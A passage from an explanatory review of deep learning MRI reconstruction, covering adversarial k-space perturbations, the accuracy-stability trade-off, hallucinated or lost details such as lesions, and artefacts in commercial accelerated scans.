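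Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage with Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared brightness of the image. In the two-coil example with responses of 0.9, a penalty weight of 0.09 cuts the amplification from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1. However, even without any disturbance, the pixels then come out as about 4.0 and 3.8 instead of 5 and 3, so the software has largely failed to separate them. In the real images, stronger regularisation also improved stability but left more blur and aliasing.

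These perturbations are hard to compare with those of Darestani and colleagues because Zhang and colleagues measured perturbation size in the zero-filled image. In the two-coil example, raising one reading by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes each solved pixel by 1 but each zero-filled pixel by only 0.01, because the two changes nearly cancel when the software combines the readings. The error is 10 times the change in the data but 100 times the change in the zero-filled image, so a perturbation that is invisible in the zero-filled image may be considerably larger in k-space. Zhang and colleagues also show example images but give no average errors. Their experiments establish that parallel imaging can break down at 4x, but not how its sensitivity compares with a network's at equal ε.

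### How total variation enlarges a bright spot

Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small artefact, so Alaifari and colleagues searched for perturbations that maximise the change inside a disk with a radius of five pixels. They tried 64 disk positions per image and kept the one that produced the largest change in any single pixel. They tested on 50 synthetic images of ellipses, each 256 by 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and simulated a single-coil scan along lines through the centre of k-space.

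The perturbations produced isolated bright spikes in the total variation reconstructions, many far above the normal brightness range. Alaifari and colleagues measured amplification by dividing the artefact's height by that of the largest peak that the perturbation alone produces after zero-filling. The average amplification with 17% of k-space sampled was as follows.

| Relative size of perturbation | Total variation | Tiramisu | Fully learned Tiramisu |
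|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4% | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 8% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The networks clearly outperformed total variation at perturbation sizes of 2% and above. At 0.5% and 1% they did no better, and their results varied widely from image to image. For total variation, the sampling rate mattered far more than the perturbation size. Amplification was about 9 with 11% of k-space sampled and about 3 with 32%.

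Alaifari and colleagues explain these factors with the same theory that justifies compressed sensing. Suppose the perturbation is the data a scanner would record from a single bright pixel of height 1. Adding it to the patient's data gives exactly the data of the patient's image with that pixel added. A single pixel contributes equally to all spatial frequencies, so with 17% of them measured, zero-filling shows it at about 0.17 of its true height. The pixel adds only a few non-zero differences to the image, so whenever the theory guarantees that total variation exactly recovers images with few such differences, it also guarantees recovery of the added pixel at full height. Amplification is then at least 1/0.17, or about 6, as in the table.

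Such a spike takes up little of the permitted perturbation. If the typical (root-mean-square) brightness of the image is 0.2, the length of the whole image is 0.2 × 256, or about 51. If the measured lines hold nearly all of the image's energy, a 2% perturbation has a length of about 1. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each pixel by 0.004. The measurements of a spike of height 1 have a length of √0.17, or 0.41, so the same perturbation is enough for a spike about 2.5 times as bright as the brightest normal pixel. That spike would also be visible in the zero-filled image, at a height of about 0.4. Alaifari and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations are visible in this way, except at very low noise levels.

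It is debatable whether the total variation reconstruction is wrong here. The data fit a patient with a bright spot, and a method that suppressed the spot would also suppress a real one with the same shape. The networks' lower amplification may therefore reflect a weaker ability to recover unfamiliar detail. Alaifari and colleagues note that training with noise influences this ability, and they expect amplification to differ in networks trained with less noise.

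The medical relevance is also uncertain, since a radiologist could dismiss a single bright pixel. The argument extends to larger shapes, but with a weaker guarantee. In the one-dimensional version, the guaranteed amplification of a flat block is the single-pixel value divided by the block's width. At 17% sampling, the argument no longer guarantees any amplification for blocks of six pixels or more, although they could still be amplified.

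### When one method's perturbation harms another

Results on whether perturbations made for one method also harm others seem contradictory at first. In tests by Darestani and colleagues, perturbations transferred poorly between the U-Net and l1 minimisation, while those Zhang and colleagues made for CG-SENSE also ruined GRAPPA and compressed-sensing reconstructions. In Alaifari and colleagues' examples, a perturbation made for the Tiramisu network produced similar artefacts in Tiramisu, a second network and total variation, where they were worst, but one made for total variation caused no visible artefacts in either network's images.

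Perturbations should transfer poorly between two methods with unrelated weaknesses, because a perturbation aimed at one would affect the other much like random noise.

CG-SENSE, GRAPPA and compressed sensing, by contrast, share a weakness because they all have to separate the same overlapping pixels using the same coils. The Tiramisu perturbation instead transferred to total variation because it put a visible feature into the data, which total variation restored along with the anatomy. The perturbation made for total variation also contained a feature, the bright spike, but the networks dampened it, possibly because isolated bright pixels resemble the noise added during their training.

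This pattern suggests that a perturbation transfers between methods when the weakness lies in the measurements, or when the data contain a feature that several methods recover. If the weakness comes from one method's weights or assumptions, the perturbation affects only that method. Antun and colleagues therefore had good evidence that the network caused the artefact when sparsity-based reconstructions stayed intact under a perturbation designed for that network.

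### Why the attacks do not settle a ranking

Darestani and colleagues stress that a search may come close to the true worst case for one method and miss it for another. Suppose that at ε = 0.02 a search finds an error of 10% for a network and 6% for a classical method, but the true worst cases are 12% and 20%. The classical method would then wrongly appear more robust. To show that it is more robust, researchers would need an upper limit on its error that is below the error already found for the network.

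For simple linear methods, the worst-case perturbation can be computed exactly. If software solves the SENSE equations exactly and without regularisation, the reconstruction error is a fixed linear function of the perturbation. The most harmful direction is then a singular vector of that function, and gradient ascent has no false maxima to get stuck on. Sparsity-based methods don't have this advantage. Finding the data that change the solution of l1 minimisation most is not a convex problem, even though l1 minimisation itself is convex and all its local minima are global.

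A ranking would also depend on how researchers measure damage. In Alaifari and colleagues' table, total variation is at least as stable as the networks against the smallest perturbations but less stable against larger ones. A measure based on the whole image could give yet another ranking.

A 2024 review by Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that deep learning methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones. That is a fair reading of these experiments, which undermine the claim that sparsity-based methods are generally stable. But the experiments do not show that networks are equally safe, because two methods can lose similar amounts of accuracy even when one visibly blurs the image and the other adds a convincing false structure.

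None of the four comparisons includes a diffusion model or a transformer, a newer type of network. Diffusion models would be especially hard to rank by attacking them. The search for a damaging perturbation has to follow the gradient through a long series of denoising steps, and the image also depends on the random noise from which a run starts. Experimenters would have to fix that noise or average over many runs to isolate the effect of the perturbation. If they then found little damage, the model might be robust, or the search might have failed.

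## Why missing measurements set accuracy against stability

When measurements are missing, two different images can produce nearly the same data. Any reconstruction method that recovers both images accurately must then react strongly to the small difference between their data. This can be shown without searching for perturbations.

### The accuracy-stability inequality

Suppose that x and x' are images of two possible patients and that their noiseless data differ by at most h, so ‖Ax − Ax'‖ ≤ h. A method f reconstructs each image to within an error d:

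‖f(Ax) − x‖ ≤ d and ‖f(Ax') − x'‖ ≤ d

One can go from x to x' in three steps: from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x', and from there to x' itself. The direct distance cannot be longer than this detour, so

‖x − x'‖ ≤ d + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax')‖ + d

and therefore

‖f(Ax) − f(Ax')‖ ≥ ‖x − x'‖ − 2d

The output changes by at least ‖x − x'‖ − 2d while the data change by at most h, so the method amplifies that change in the data by a factor of at least (‖x − x'‖ − 2d) / h.

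For example, let x' be x plus a small lesion of length 1 that lies almost entirely in the null space, so that adding it changes the data by only 0.01. A method that recovers both images to within 0.1 must then change its output by at least 0.8, an amplification of at least 80. If the whole scan's data have a length of 50, the relative change in the data is ε = 0.0002, one hundredth of a 2% perturbation. Accepting a larger error lowers the required amplification.

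| Error allowed on both images (d) | Smallest possible amplification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.495 | 1 |

In the last row, the method returns almost the same image for both patients, with the lesion at about half its true strength.

If h is zero, the two patients' data are identical, so the method gives both the same image. The images (5, 1, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 4, 1) from the four-pixel example are √2 apart, so any method has an error of at least √2/2, or about 0.71, on one of them. The best compromise is their midpoint, (4.5, 1, 3.5, 1).

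The inequality also applies when there is no null space but some changes to the image barely affect the data. In the two-coil example with a weaker response of 0.9, opposite changes of 1 in the two pixels change each reading by only 0.1, and the inequality gives the tenfold amplification. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses this trade-off for neural networks on problems with enough measurements.

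### False details from a stable method

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) develops the inequality into a theory of false details ("kernel" is another name for the null space). Its original version includes a tumour of length 0.4 whose measurements have a length of only about 0.0056. To recover the image to within 0.05 both with and without this tumour, a method would have to amplify some change in the data at least 54 times.

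A method can avoid such amplification by reconstructing only one of the two images accurately and getting the other wrong. Suppose a method recovers the image with the lesion to within δ, the lesion's measurements have a length of at most δ, and the method never amplifies a change in the data by more than a factor of L. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if the patient has no lesion and the noise has a length of at most δ, the output is still within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the lesion. If the lesion has a length of 1, δ = 0.01 and L = 1, the reconstruction for a patient without the lesion is within 0.03 of the image that shows it.

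The healthy patient's noisy data are within 2δ of the data from the image with the lesion, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The method's error on the image with the lesion is at most δ, so the healthy patient's reconstruction is within (2L + 1)δ of that image. If the method is instead accurate on the healthy image, the same argument shows that it will miss a real lesion. A stable method can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

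Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training a network to recover a brain image from 20% of k-space. They had added two drawings to the image, a thumb that was clearly present in the measurements and a Mickey Mouse that they had constructed to lie in the null space. Given data from the brain without either drawing, the network added the mouse but not the thumb. In a similar experiment with simulated CT data, a network added the letters "SIAM" to a clean image.

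These experiments confirm that a network can transfer an invisible detail, but Gottschling and colleagues had trained the networks to recover exactly those details. The researchers also prove that any family of networks contains one that transfers a given detail. The network in the proof has all its final weights set to zero and returns the same stored image whatever the data. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such a network.

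### Whole regions of harmful data

Gottschling and colleagues prove that for continuous methods, meaning those whose output does not jump, a small ball of harmful perturbations surrounds each harmful one. If one perturbation causes a large change in the output, a slightly different perturbation must cause nearly the same change. This matters because real noise would never exactly hit an isolated point. For the same reason, the instability persists for slightly different patients. The theorem does not give the radius of these balls.

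Noise whose probability density is positive everywhere has some chance of landing in any ball. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that instabilities and false details "are not rare events", but the theorem establishes only that their probability is above zero. For random noise to have a tenth of its length along the most harmful direction, it would have to deviate by more than 30 standard deviations. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 10^197, which is too small for any hospital ever to see it happen.

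The theorem also describes Gaussian noise that causes damage with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The average of this noise is the harmful perturbation itself rather than zero, and its random part is small enough to stay inside the ball, so adding the noise amounts to adding the perturbation with slight random variation. A further theorem covers Gaussian noise whose variance shrinks as the number of measurements grows, but the probability of damage again approaches 1 only if the average is close to a harmful perturbation.

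The original version of *The troublesome kernel* gives more direct evidence about random noise, from an experiment on Deep MRI, one of the networks that Antun and colleagues had attacked. The researchers drew 100 vectors of zero-mean Gaussian noise and picked by eye the one that did the most damage. With that noise, the network's image lost an anatomical feature and still looked realistic. If none of the other 99 vectors did visible damage, the true rate of visible damage for this image could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. Even the lower rate would matter in a hospital that reconstructs thousands of slices a day. But the experiment covers one image and one early network, and because the researchers chose the vector by eye, we don't know how many of the others caused smaller losses.

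Gottschling and colleagues also tested AUTOMAP with Gaussian noise whose average came from three worst-case perturbations. They had computed these perturbations for a different image, yet the noise still caused obvious artefacts. This suggests that some harmful perturbations depend more on the network than on the patient, so a fault that disturbs every scan in the same way could damage many of them.

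### Kernel size as a limit on accuracy

The accuracy of the best possible method depends on how far apart two images can be and still fit the same data. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set of the data y as all images that could have produced y with noise of length less than s. The diameter of this set is the largest distance between any two of its images, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all data that the scanner might record.

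Every method has a worst-case error of at least half the kernel size. If two images could both have produced the data y, the method returns the same output for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. No larger lower limit holds for every method. In the example of the lesion with 0.01 of its length in the data, noise slightly longer than 0.005 can make the two patients' data coincide, so every method has a worst-case error of at least 0.5.

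The smallest worst-case error that any reconstruction method can achieve depends heavily on which images count as possible. In the four-pixel example, the data show that the first and third pixels sum to 8 and that the second and fourth sum to 2. If every image with non-negative pixels is possible, (8, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 8, 2) both fit the data. They are about 11.7 apart, so any method will have an error of at least 5.8 on one of them. If, in addition, the first and third pixels differ by at most 2, the largest distance between images that fit the data falls to 4, and the smallest worst-case error falls to 2. If only (5, 1, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 4, 1) are possible, the smallest worst-case error is 0.71.

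Kernel size ignores how common each image is. An average version accounts for this by drawing two images independently from the patients whose scans could have produced the same data. By the triangle inequality, half the average distance between the two images is a lower limit on a method's average error for those data. Suppose 1% of these patients have the lesion of length 1 and the others do not. Two draws then differ about 2% of the time, so the average error must be at least about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the worst case. A method that always leaves the lesion out misses every lesion, but its average error is 0.01, which is practically the best possible.

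Low error on the training scans does not guarantee the smallest possible worst-case error. Gottschling and colleagues prove this with two images that produce the same measurements because their difference lies in the null space. A method trained to recover one image perfectly has an error on the other equal to the distance between them, while a method that returns their midpoint has half that error on each. For a radiologist, the midpoint may be no better. If only one of the images contains a lesion, the midpoint would show a faint lesion in every patient with those measurements.

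### When a method transfers a false detail

For their main theorem, Iagaru and colleagues assume that a method's output is always a possible image and that it is consistent, meaning that its simulated measurements agree with the data to within the noise limit s. The true image is x, and the false detail is z, so that x + z is also a possible image. The method transfers the detail at size η, for a chosen set of noise vectors, if

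- every output is within η of x + z and at least η away from x, and
- at least one output is exactly x + z.

The theorem relies on the fact that two images with different noise can give the same data. The true image x with noise e gives the data Ax + e, and so does the image x + z with noise e − Az. If η is at most half the length of the detail z, the method therefore transfers z to x if and only if it reconstructs x + z exactly for at least one of the shifted noise vectors e − Az and to within η for all of them. Any output within η of x + z is at least η from x, so reconstructing x + z accurately means adding a false detail when the true image is x.

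A consistent method can thus transfer only details whose measurements have a length of at most 2s. Checking a reconstruction against the data can therefore expose a false lesion that would leave a strong trace in k-space, but not one that would leave almost none. Gottschling and colleagues similarly conclude that designing a network to match the data exactly does not prevent the failures in their theorems.

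The theorem is useful in practice because applying it does not require the true image. A radiologist who doubts a detail can ask whether a realistic image without it fits the same data. If one does, the data cannot confirm that the detail is real.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that the transfer of small details is "inevitable". For a consistent method that returns one possible image for the data y, this applies to every size η below half the diameter of the feasible set, because some other image in the set is always at least half the diameter away from the output. The theorem therefore concerns some patient who could have produced the data, but the reconstruction may still be correct for the actual patient.

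### Two algorithms for measuring the ambiguity

Nobody has a complete list of possible images, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate feasible sets from a collection of existing scans. Their first algorithm simulates the measurements of every image in the collection, records the images whose measurements agree with the data y to within the noise limit, and calculates the distances between these images. The second algorithm finds the largest of these distances.

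The estimated diameter approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows, provided the scans are random samples and every kind of possible image has some chance of appearing. Half of this estimate is therefore a lower limit on the worst-case error, even when the collection is small. A small estimate does not show that a reconstruction is safe, because the collection may lack the image that would reveal the ambiguity. If no image in the collection agrees with y, the algorithms give no answer.

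### The experiment on brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues tried this search on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI. They combined the coil images of each slice into one and simulated a single-coil scan at 8x acceleration, with 22 fully sampled central lines. They then looked for the pairs of slices with the most similar measurements, but found no two real slices that could have produced the same data. Even in the closest pairs, the fastMRI U-Net reconstructed details in each slice that were absent from the other, so the measurements differed by more than noise could explain.

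Iagaru and colleagues instead built such pairs by hand. They took a detail from one scan, placed it in another, and kept only the part of the change that lies in the null space. They then blended the edges, which slightly changed the measurements. Using this method, they added or removed blood vessels, replaced the fluid-filled central ventricle, and added a cyst of the pineal gland. The altered scans looked realistic, but the U-Net produced nearly the same images as for the originals, with none of the changes. If the scan with the added cyst showed the patient's true anatomy, the network would have missed the cyst.

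The same procedure worked less well with a larger mass, because the measurements captured much of it. Keeping only the mass's null-space part changed its appearance so much that it was unclear whether it still looked realistic. A consistent method could not have produced the original mass from the unaltered scan's data.

In one test, Iagaru and colleagues treated an altered scan as the truth and compared 11 U-Net reconstructions, most of them from data with fresh noise. The average difference per pixel in the altered region was at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ between the first reconstruction and any other, but at least 1.25 × 10⁻³ between each reconstruction and the assumed truth. The error was therefore about 94 times as large as the variation between reconstructions, and repeating the reconstruction with slightly different noise would not have revealed it.

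In a larger test, they replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs of original and altered scans. They removed pairs whose measurements were too different, whose reconstructions did not fit the data, or whose U-Net outputs differed too much relative to the detail. For each pair, they recorded the larger of the U-Net's errors on the two scans. This error was rarely as low as the theoretical limit of half the distance between the scans, but it was usually of the same order of magnitude. In some cases it exceeded the full distance, so two images were too few to estimate how large an error could be.

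The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality for any output, so the test could not have contradicted it. The test does show that the U-Net's errors are not vastly larger than the limit, at least for pairs selected in this way. The pairs are useful evidence only if the altered scans are anatomically possible, which Iagaru and colleagues assumed after inspecting examples.

They acknowledge that the noise level is also uncertain. They accepted pairs with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 between the two sets of measurements. If this is in decibels, the usual unit, the two sets can differ by about 3% of their length, slightly more than in most of the attacks on networks. If a real scan had less noise than that, a better method could tell some of these pairs apart.

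### How far the theory reaches

The inequality does not depend on how a method works, so it also applies to classical methods such as total variation. When Alaifari and colleagues added a bright pixel of height 1 to an image, the measurements at 17% sampling changed by a vector of length only 0.41. Any method that recovers the image perfectly both with and without that pixel must amplify that change at least 2.4 times.

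Gottschling and colleagues nevertheless argue that sparsity-based methods usually avoid the failures they describe. Their argument applies when the sampling mask suits the transform, so that any two images with few non-zero coefficients and nearly the same measurements must be close to each other. Compressed sensing theory gives conditions that guarantee this. Sparsity-based methods thus avoid the conflict by ruling out most images in advance. If a patient's anatomy does not fit the assumption of sparsity, the guarantee weakens and the method may blur or omit a detail. The inequality still holds in that case because the error d is large.

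More measurements reduce the conflict between accuracy and stability for every method. Gottschling and colleagues give the example of a 256 by 256 pixel image at 25% sampling, where 16,384 measurements leave a null space of 49,152 of the 65,536 dimensions. That calculation assumes a single coil. With 15 coils at the same acceleration, a detail that one coil would miss often has some effect on the combined data. The brain experiment also simulated a single coil, and at 8x acceleration, so it probably overstates how much detail a modern multi-coil scan would miss at 4x.

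None of the theorems estimates how often real scans fall into a harmful region. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a network that is accurate on its training and test scans can add or remove a detail in nearly all other images of the same class. But they construct that class for the proof, by taking one training image and adding many versions of a detail that is nearly invisible to the scanner. Images of real patients could include many pairs that differ by such a detail, or very few. To find out, researchers would need to know how often patients differ in medically important ways that the chosen coils and sampling mask barely record.

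## Small lesions lost and false details added

In the 2019 fastMRI challenge, research groups competed to reconstruct accelerated knee scans. According to Darestani and colleagues, every network failed to show a tear in one knee's meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. Such a tear may require surgery, yet even the high-scoring networks missed it. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* that top entries also lost small bony outgrowths beneath the cartilage. In the 2020 challenge, several of the radiologists judging the entries said none of the 8x reconstructions would be clinically acceptable.

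A reconstruction can score well and still miss a small lesion, because the lesion hardly affects an average over the whole image. Losing a faint 10-pixel lesion might lower PSNR by 0.07 dB, and SSIM is no more sensitive. SSIM is averaged over all positions of a small window. A 7 by 7 pixel window has 98,596 positions in a 320 by 320 slice, and a lesion 2 pixels wide and 5 pixels long touches only 88 of them. Even if SSIM fell from 0.9 to 0 at all 88, the average for the slice would drop by 0.0008.

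Training also barely penalizes a network for erasing small lesions. Suppose a U-Net's average absolute error is 1% of the maximum brightness. Erasing a 10-pixel lesion that differs from its surroundings by a fifth of the maximum raises the error for that slice by about 0.2%. If one slice in a hundred contains such a lesion, erasing all of them raises the training error by 0.002%.

### Searching for features that a network drops

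A lesion can disappear because the scanner skipped the k-space lines that carried it, in which case no method could reliably recover it. Or the measured lines may contain the lesion, but the network removes it as if it were an artefact. In 2020, Cheng, Calivá and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Addressing the False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. They added small synthetic features to knee images and searched for ones that a network failed to reproduce. Calivá and colleagues then extended the work to real lesions.

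The software places a randomly shaped feature of 10 connected pixels at a random spot within the central 120 by 120 pixels of a fully sampled image. It then deletes k-space lines as usual, runs the network, and checks the output against the altered full image, comparing only the feature and a five-pixel border around it. It includes the border because a feature can also vanish by blending into its background. The software tries 11 features per slice and keeps the one with the largest error. Calivá and colleagues counted a feature as lost when the squared error in this area exceeded a quarter of the squared brightness there, because features had visibly disappeared above that level.

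These features are visible, unlike the worst-case perturbations in earlier attacks, and a correct reconstruction should include them. They resemble the card symbols of Antun and colleagues, except that a search chooses their shape and position. Calivá and colleagues could not use ordinary gradient ascent to choose the position because the software cannot differentiate with respect to it. They could estimate the gradient by shifting the feature slightly, but random search had worked better.

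At 4x acceleration, the fastMRI U-Net lost at least one of the 11 features in 88.9% of slices. If each feature had the same independent chance of being lost, that chance would be about 18%. Calivá and colleagues also tested I-RIM, a network that refines an image repeatedly and had won the single-coil track of the 2019 challenge. I-RIM lost at least one feature in 10.6% of slices at 4x, which corresponds to a chance of about 1% per feature under the same assumption, but in 91.0% of slices at 8x.

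Missing data could not explain most of these losses, because more than 99% of the features changed the undersampled image by more than a set noise tolerance. The network's error was only slightly lower for features that caused larger changes, with a correlation of −0.14 between the error and the size of the change.

This is compatible with the finding by Iagaru and colleagues that realistic details can leave almost no trace in the data, because they built those details by keeping only the part of a change that lies in the null space. A randomly shaped spot usually leaves more of a trace. For example, a single bright pixel contributes equally to all spatial frequencies, so a scan that measures a quarter of them records a quarter of its energy, or half its magnitude (√0.25). Wider spots have more of their energy in the fully sampled centre of k-space. A compact lesion is therefore weaker in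 the data of a 4x scan but rarely absent, and a better network could often recover it.

### Training on the lost features

To make a network keep small features, Calivá and colleagues continued training it on both original and altered images, with the loss

ordinary image loss + 10 × error in and around the added feature

The factor of 10 gives a few pixels far more influence than they have in an average over the slice. Because the features came from random search, the procedure amounts to adding examples to the training data. For comparison, Calivá and colleagues also trained versions that gave the extra weight to real lesions, which a radiologist had marked with boxes.

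| Network and extra training | Slices with a lost feature, 4x | Slices with a lost feature, 8x | PSNR, 4x | PSNR, 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, none | 88.9% | 93.0% | 31.85 | 29.85 |
| U-Net, synthetic features | 3.4% | 13.4% | 31.78 | 29.84 |
| U-Net, real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% | 31.76 | 29.81 |
| I-RIM, none | 10.6% | 91.0% | 32.45 | 30.95 |
| I-RIM, synthetic features | 0.01% | 2.9% | 32.48 | 30.98 |
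| I-RIM, real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% | 32.57 | 31.07 |

Training on synthetic features nearly eliminated the feature losses at 4x acceleration, while PSNR changed by less than 0.1 dB. A developer who looked only at PSNR would have no reason to prefer the retrained U-Net. These results confirm that the data contained enough information to recover most of the features.

Training on real lesions gave no such protection and made I-RIM more likely to drop synthetic features at 4x acceleration. Calivá and colleagues suggest that the synthetic features may not represent real abnormalities well. If so, a model that retains one kind may not retain the other.

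### Results on real knee lesions

The radiologist had drawn boxes around cartilage defects, bone marrow lesions, meniscal lesions and cysts in 468 training scans and 97 validation scans. Training on synthetic features changed the average squared error inside the validation boxes by less than 2%. The U-Net's error rose slightly at 4x acceleration and fell slightly at 8x, while I-RIM's did the opposite. Training on real lesions lowered I-RIM's error by about 9% at both accelerations, but the U-Net's error rose by 4% at 4x and fell by 4% at 8x.

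A lesion can still be unrecognisable when pixel error is lower, so Calivá and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect abnormalities in small image patches. It detected 78.4% of abnormal 64-by-64-pixel patches from full scans and 60.1% of those from the U-Net's 8x reconstructions. Training the U-Net on synthetic features raised the latter figure to 62.0%, and training it on real lesions raised it to 67.9%. The same two kinds of training lowered the figure for I-RIM from 75.6% to 74.4% and 72.0%, respectively.

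The paper's abstract reports a 4.8% reduction in missed features. This matches the relative change in the results for 32 by 32 pixel patches at 4x, where the share of abnormal patches that the classifier missed fell from 10.26% to 9.77%, or about half a percentage point. Calivá and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the classifier's results for the original and retrained U-Nets.

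The classifier is also an imperfect measure of how many lesions survive reconstruction. With the smaller patches at 4x, it found more of the abnormalities in U-Net images (89.7%) than in the full scans (86.1%), but it also raised more false alarms. A reconstruction cannot contain more real lesions than the full scan, so the classifier must have been responding partly to changes in texture. The radiologist who inspected the retrained networks' images saw only slight improvements. All of these experiments simulated a single coil, so the loss rates may not apply to a modern multi-coil scan.

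### Whether better networks lose fewer details

Darestani and colleagues tested how well the U-Net, VarNet, l1 minimisation and the untrained ConvDecoder recover small features from multi-coil data at 4x acceleration. They did not use Cheng and colleagues' search because, like the searches for worst-case perturbations, it might work better against one method than another.

Instead, they moved the same feature, a square of 3 by 3 pixels at the image's maximum brightness, across a test image. At each position, they simulated the scan, reconstructed the image with all four methods, and measured the error inside the square. This produced a map for each method showing where small details are hardest to recover. L1 minimisation and VarNet did worse in dark regions, even though the square was bright. Since l1 minimisation has no trained weights, training cannot be the only reason that a method is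 weaker in some parts of an image.

The square is far brighter than most lesions, so Darestani and colleagues also used 22 fastMRI knee images with real abnormalities, annotated for a study by Cheng and colleagues. They measured the squared error only in the region of each abnormality. VarNet had the lowest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and l1 minimisation. The methods ranked in the same order on SSIM over the whole image, which was linearly related to the error in the abnormal regions.

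This is good evidence against the idea that networks achieve high scores by losing small lesions that classical methods would preserve. On average, the method with the best overall image also came closest to the full scan inside the lesions. But the comparison measured average error, not how many lesions became unrecognisable. A method that hid one lesion in 50 would probably hide none in a sample of 22 images. The networks that lost the meniscal tear also had high overall scores, which shows why it matters to count lost lesions.

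### Perturbations aimed at a lesion

Morshuis and colleagues combined the two approaches by searching for k-space noise that damages the part of an image on which a diagnosis depends. They took boxes around abnormalities from fastMRI+, a set of expert annotations for fastMRI scans, and tried to solve

maximise ‖S ⊙ (f(y + e) − X)‖ subject to ‖e_i‖ ≤ η ‖y_i‖ for every coil i

Here X is the image from the full scan, and S is a mask that equals 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, so only errors inside the box count. The limit η applies to each coil's data separately. This keeps the whole perturbation within η times the length of the full data and prevents the search from concentrating all of it in one or two coils.

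The mask makes a large difference because a lesion occupies so little of the image. A box of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1.6% of a 320 by 320 slice, so a search for the largest total error is unlikely to focus on it. In one example, the full scan showed a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament. When Morshuis and colleagues attacked VarNet's 8x reconstruction of the whole image, the ligament changed only slightly. When they attacked the box alone, the ligament looked more uniform and better defined, so a radiologist might miss the rupture. In their other examples, perturbations made a mild sprain look like a more serious injury.

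The perturbations had a norm of at most 2.5% of the norm of each coil's data, similar in scale to the real noise in the images. But very little of random noise lies along the most harmful direction. The attacks therefore show that a small disturbance can lead to a wrong diagnosis, but they don't show how often ordinary noise does so.

The synthetic features of Cheng and colleagues are closer to clinical practice in one respect, because they require no unusual noise. They change the patient's anatomy, and the network leaves that change out of its reconstruction even though the data are otherwise ordinary.

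### New artefacts in accelerated clinical scans

Networks also add false details without an attack. Iagaru and colleagues note that such details appeared even in the highest-ranked entries to the 2020 fastMRI challenge. Haller (2025) warns in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that at very high acceleration, commercial products may add false lesions or remove real ones, and urges radiologists and health systems to evaluate them critically.

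*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim and colleagues, *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, 2025) compared accelerated scans that used Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost with standard scans. In the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences (the series of images that make up an examination) looked as good as the standard scan or better. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly delineated.

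In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there. A radiologist who compares several sequences can therefore catch some false details.

Iagaru and colleagues cite these results as evidence that false details are not rare in MRI, but the 84.8% figure supports a weaker claim because it includes sequences with any new artefact. A radiologist might recognise many of these artefacts at once, and the figure does not measure the share of sequences with a convincing false lesion. The results do show that readers can rate an image highly even when it contains new artefacts.

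### Separating the network from the acceleration

The scans that Hakim and colleagues compared differed in both the amount of data collected and the reconstruction software, so either could have caused the new artefacts. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* has the same limitation. It compares a conventional scan at twofold acceleration (3 minutes 51 seconds) with a Deep Resolve Boost scan at fourfold acceleration (2 minutes 37 seconds).

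Changing the acceleration alone can move an artefact to an unexpected place. When a scanner measures every second line of k-space, filling the missing lines with zeros adds a copy of the anatomy displaced by half the field of view. With every fourth line, the copies lie a quarter of the field of view apart. Parallel imaging removes these copies imperfectly, so a remnant of a bright or pulsating structure may lie over tissue that was clear at the lower acceleration.

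The network can make such a remnant easier to see. In the manufacturer's advice for users of Deep Resolve, Zeller explains that removing noise may accentuate known artefacts, whose location depends on the acceleration factor. An artefact with a brightness of 3 is hard to see in noise with a standard deviation of 5, but obvious when the network reduces the noise to 1. Readers would call that artefact new, although it was already there. Zeller's examples are pulsation artefacts and tissue outside the field of view that folds into coronal or sagittal images. The images that showed false temporal lobe lesions in the two patients were coronal, so infolding is one possible explanation for those lesions.

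Researchers can isolate the network's effect by reconstructing the same raw data with and without it. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast MRI, comparing Deep Resolve with conventional software. The network improved the signal-to-noise ratio, and readers found structures easier to see. Measured contrast barely changed, but perceived contrast improved substantially because the network suppressed noise and sharpened edges. Readers' impressions are thus a poor guide to how faithfully an image reproduces the tissue.

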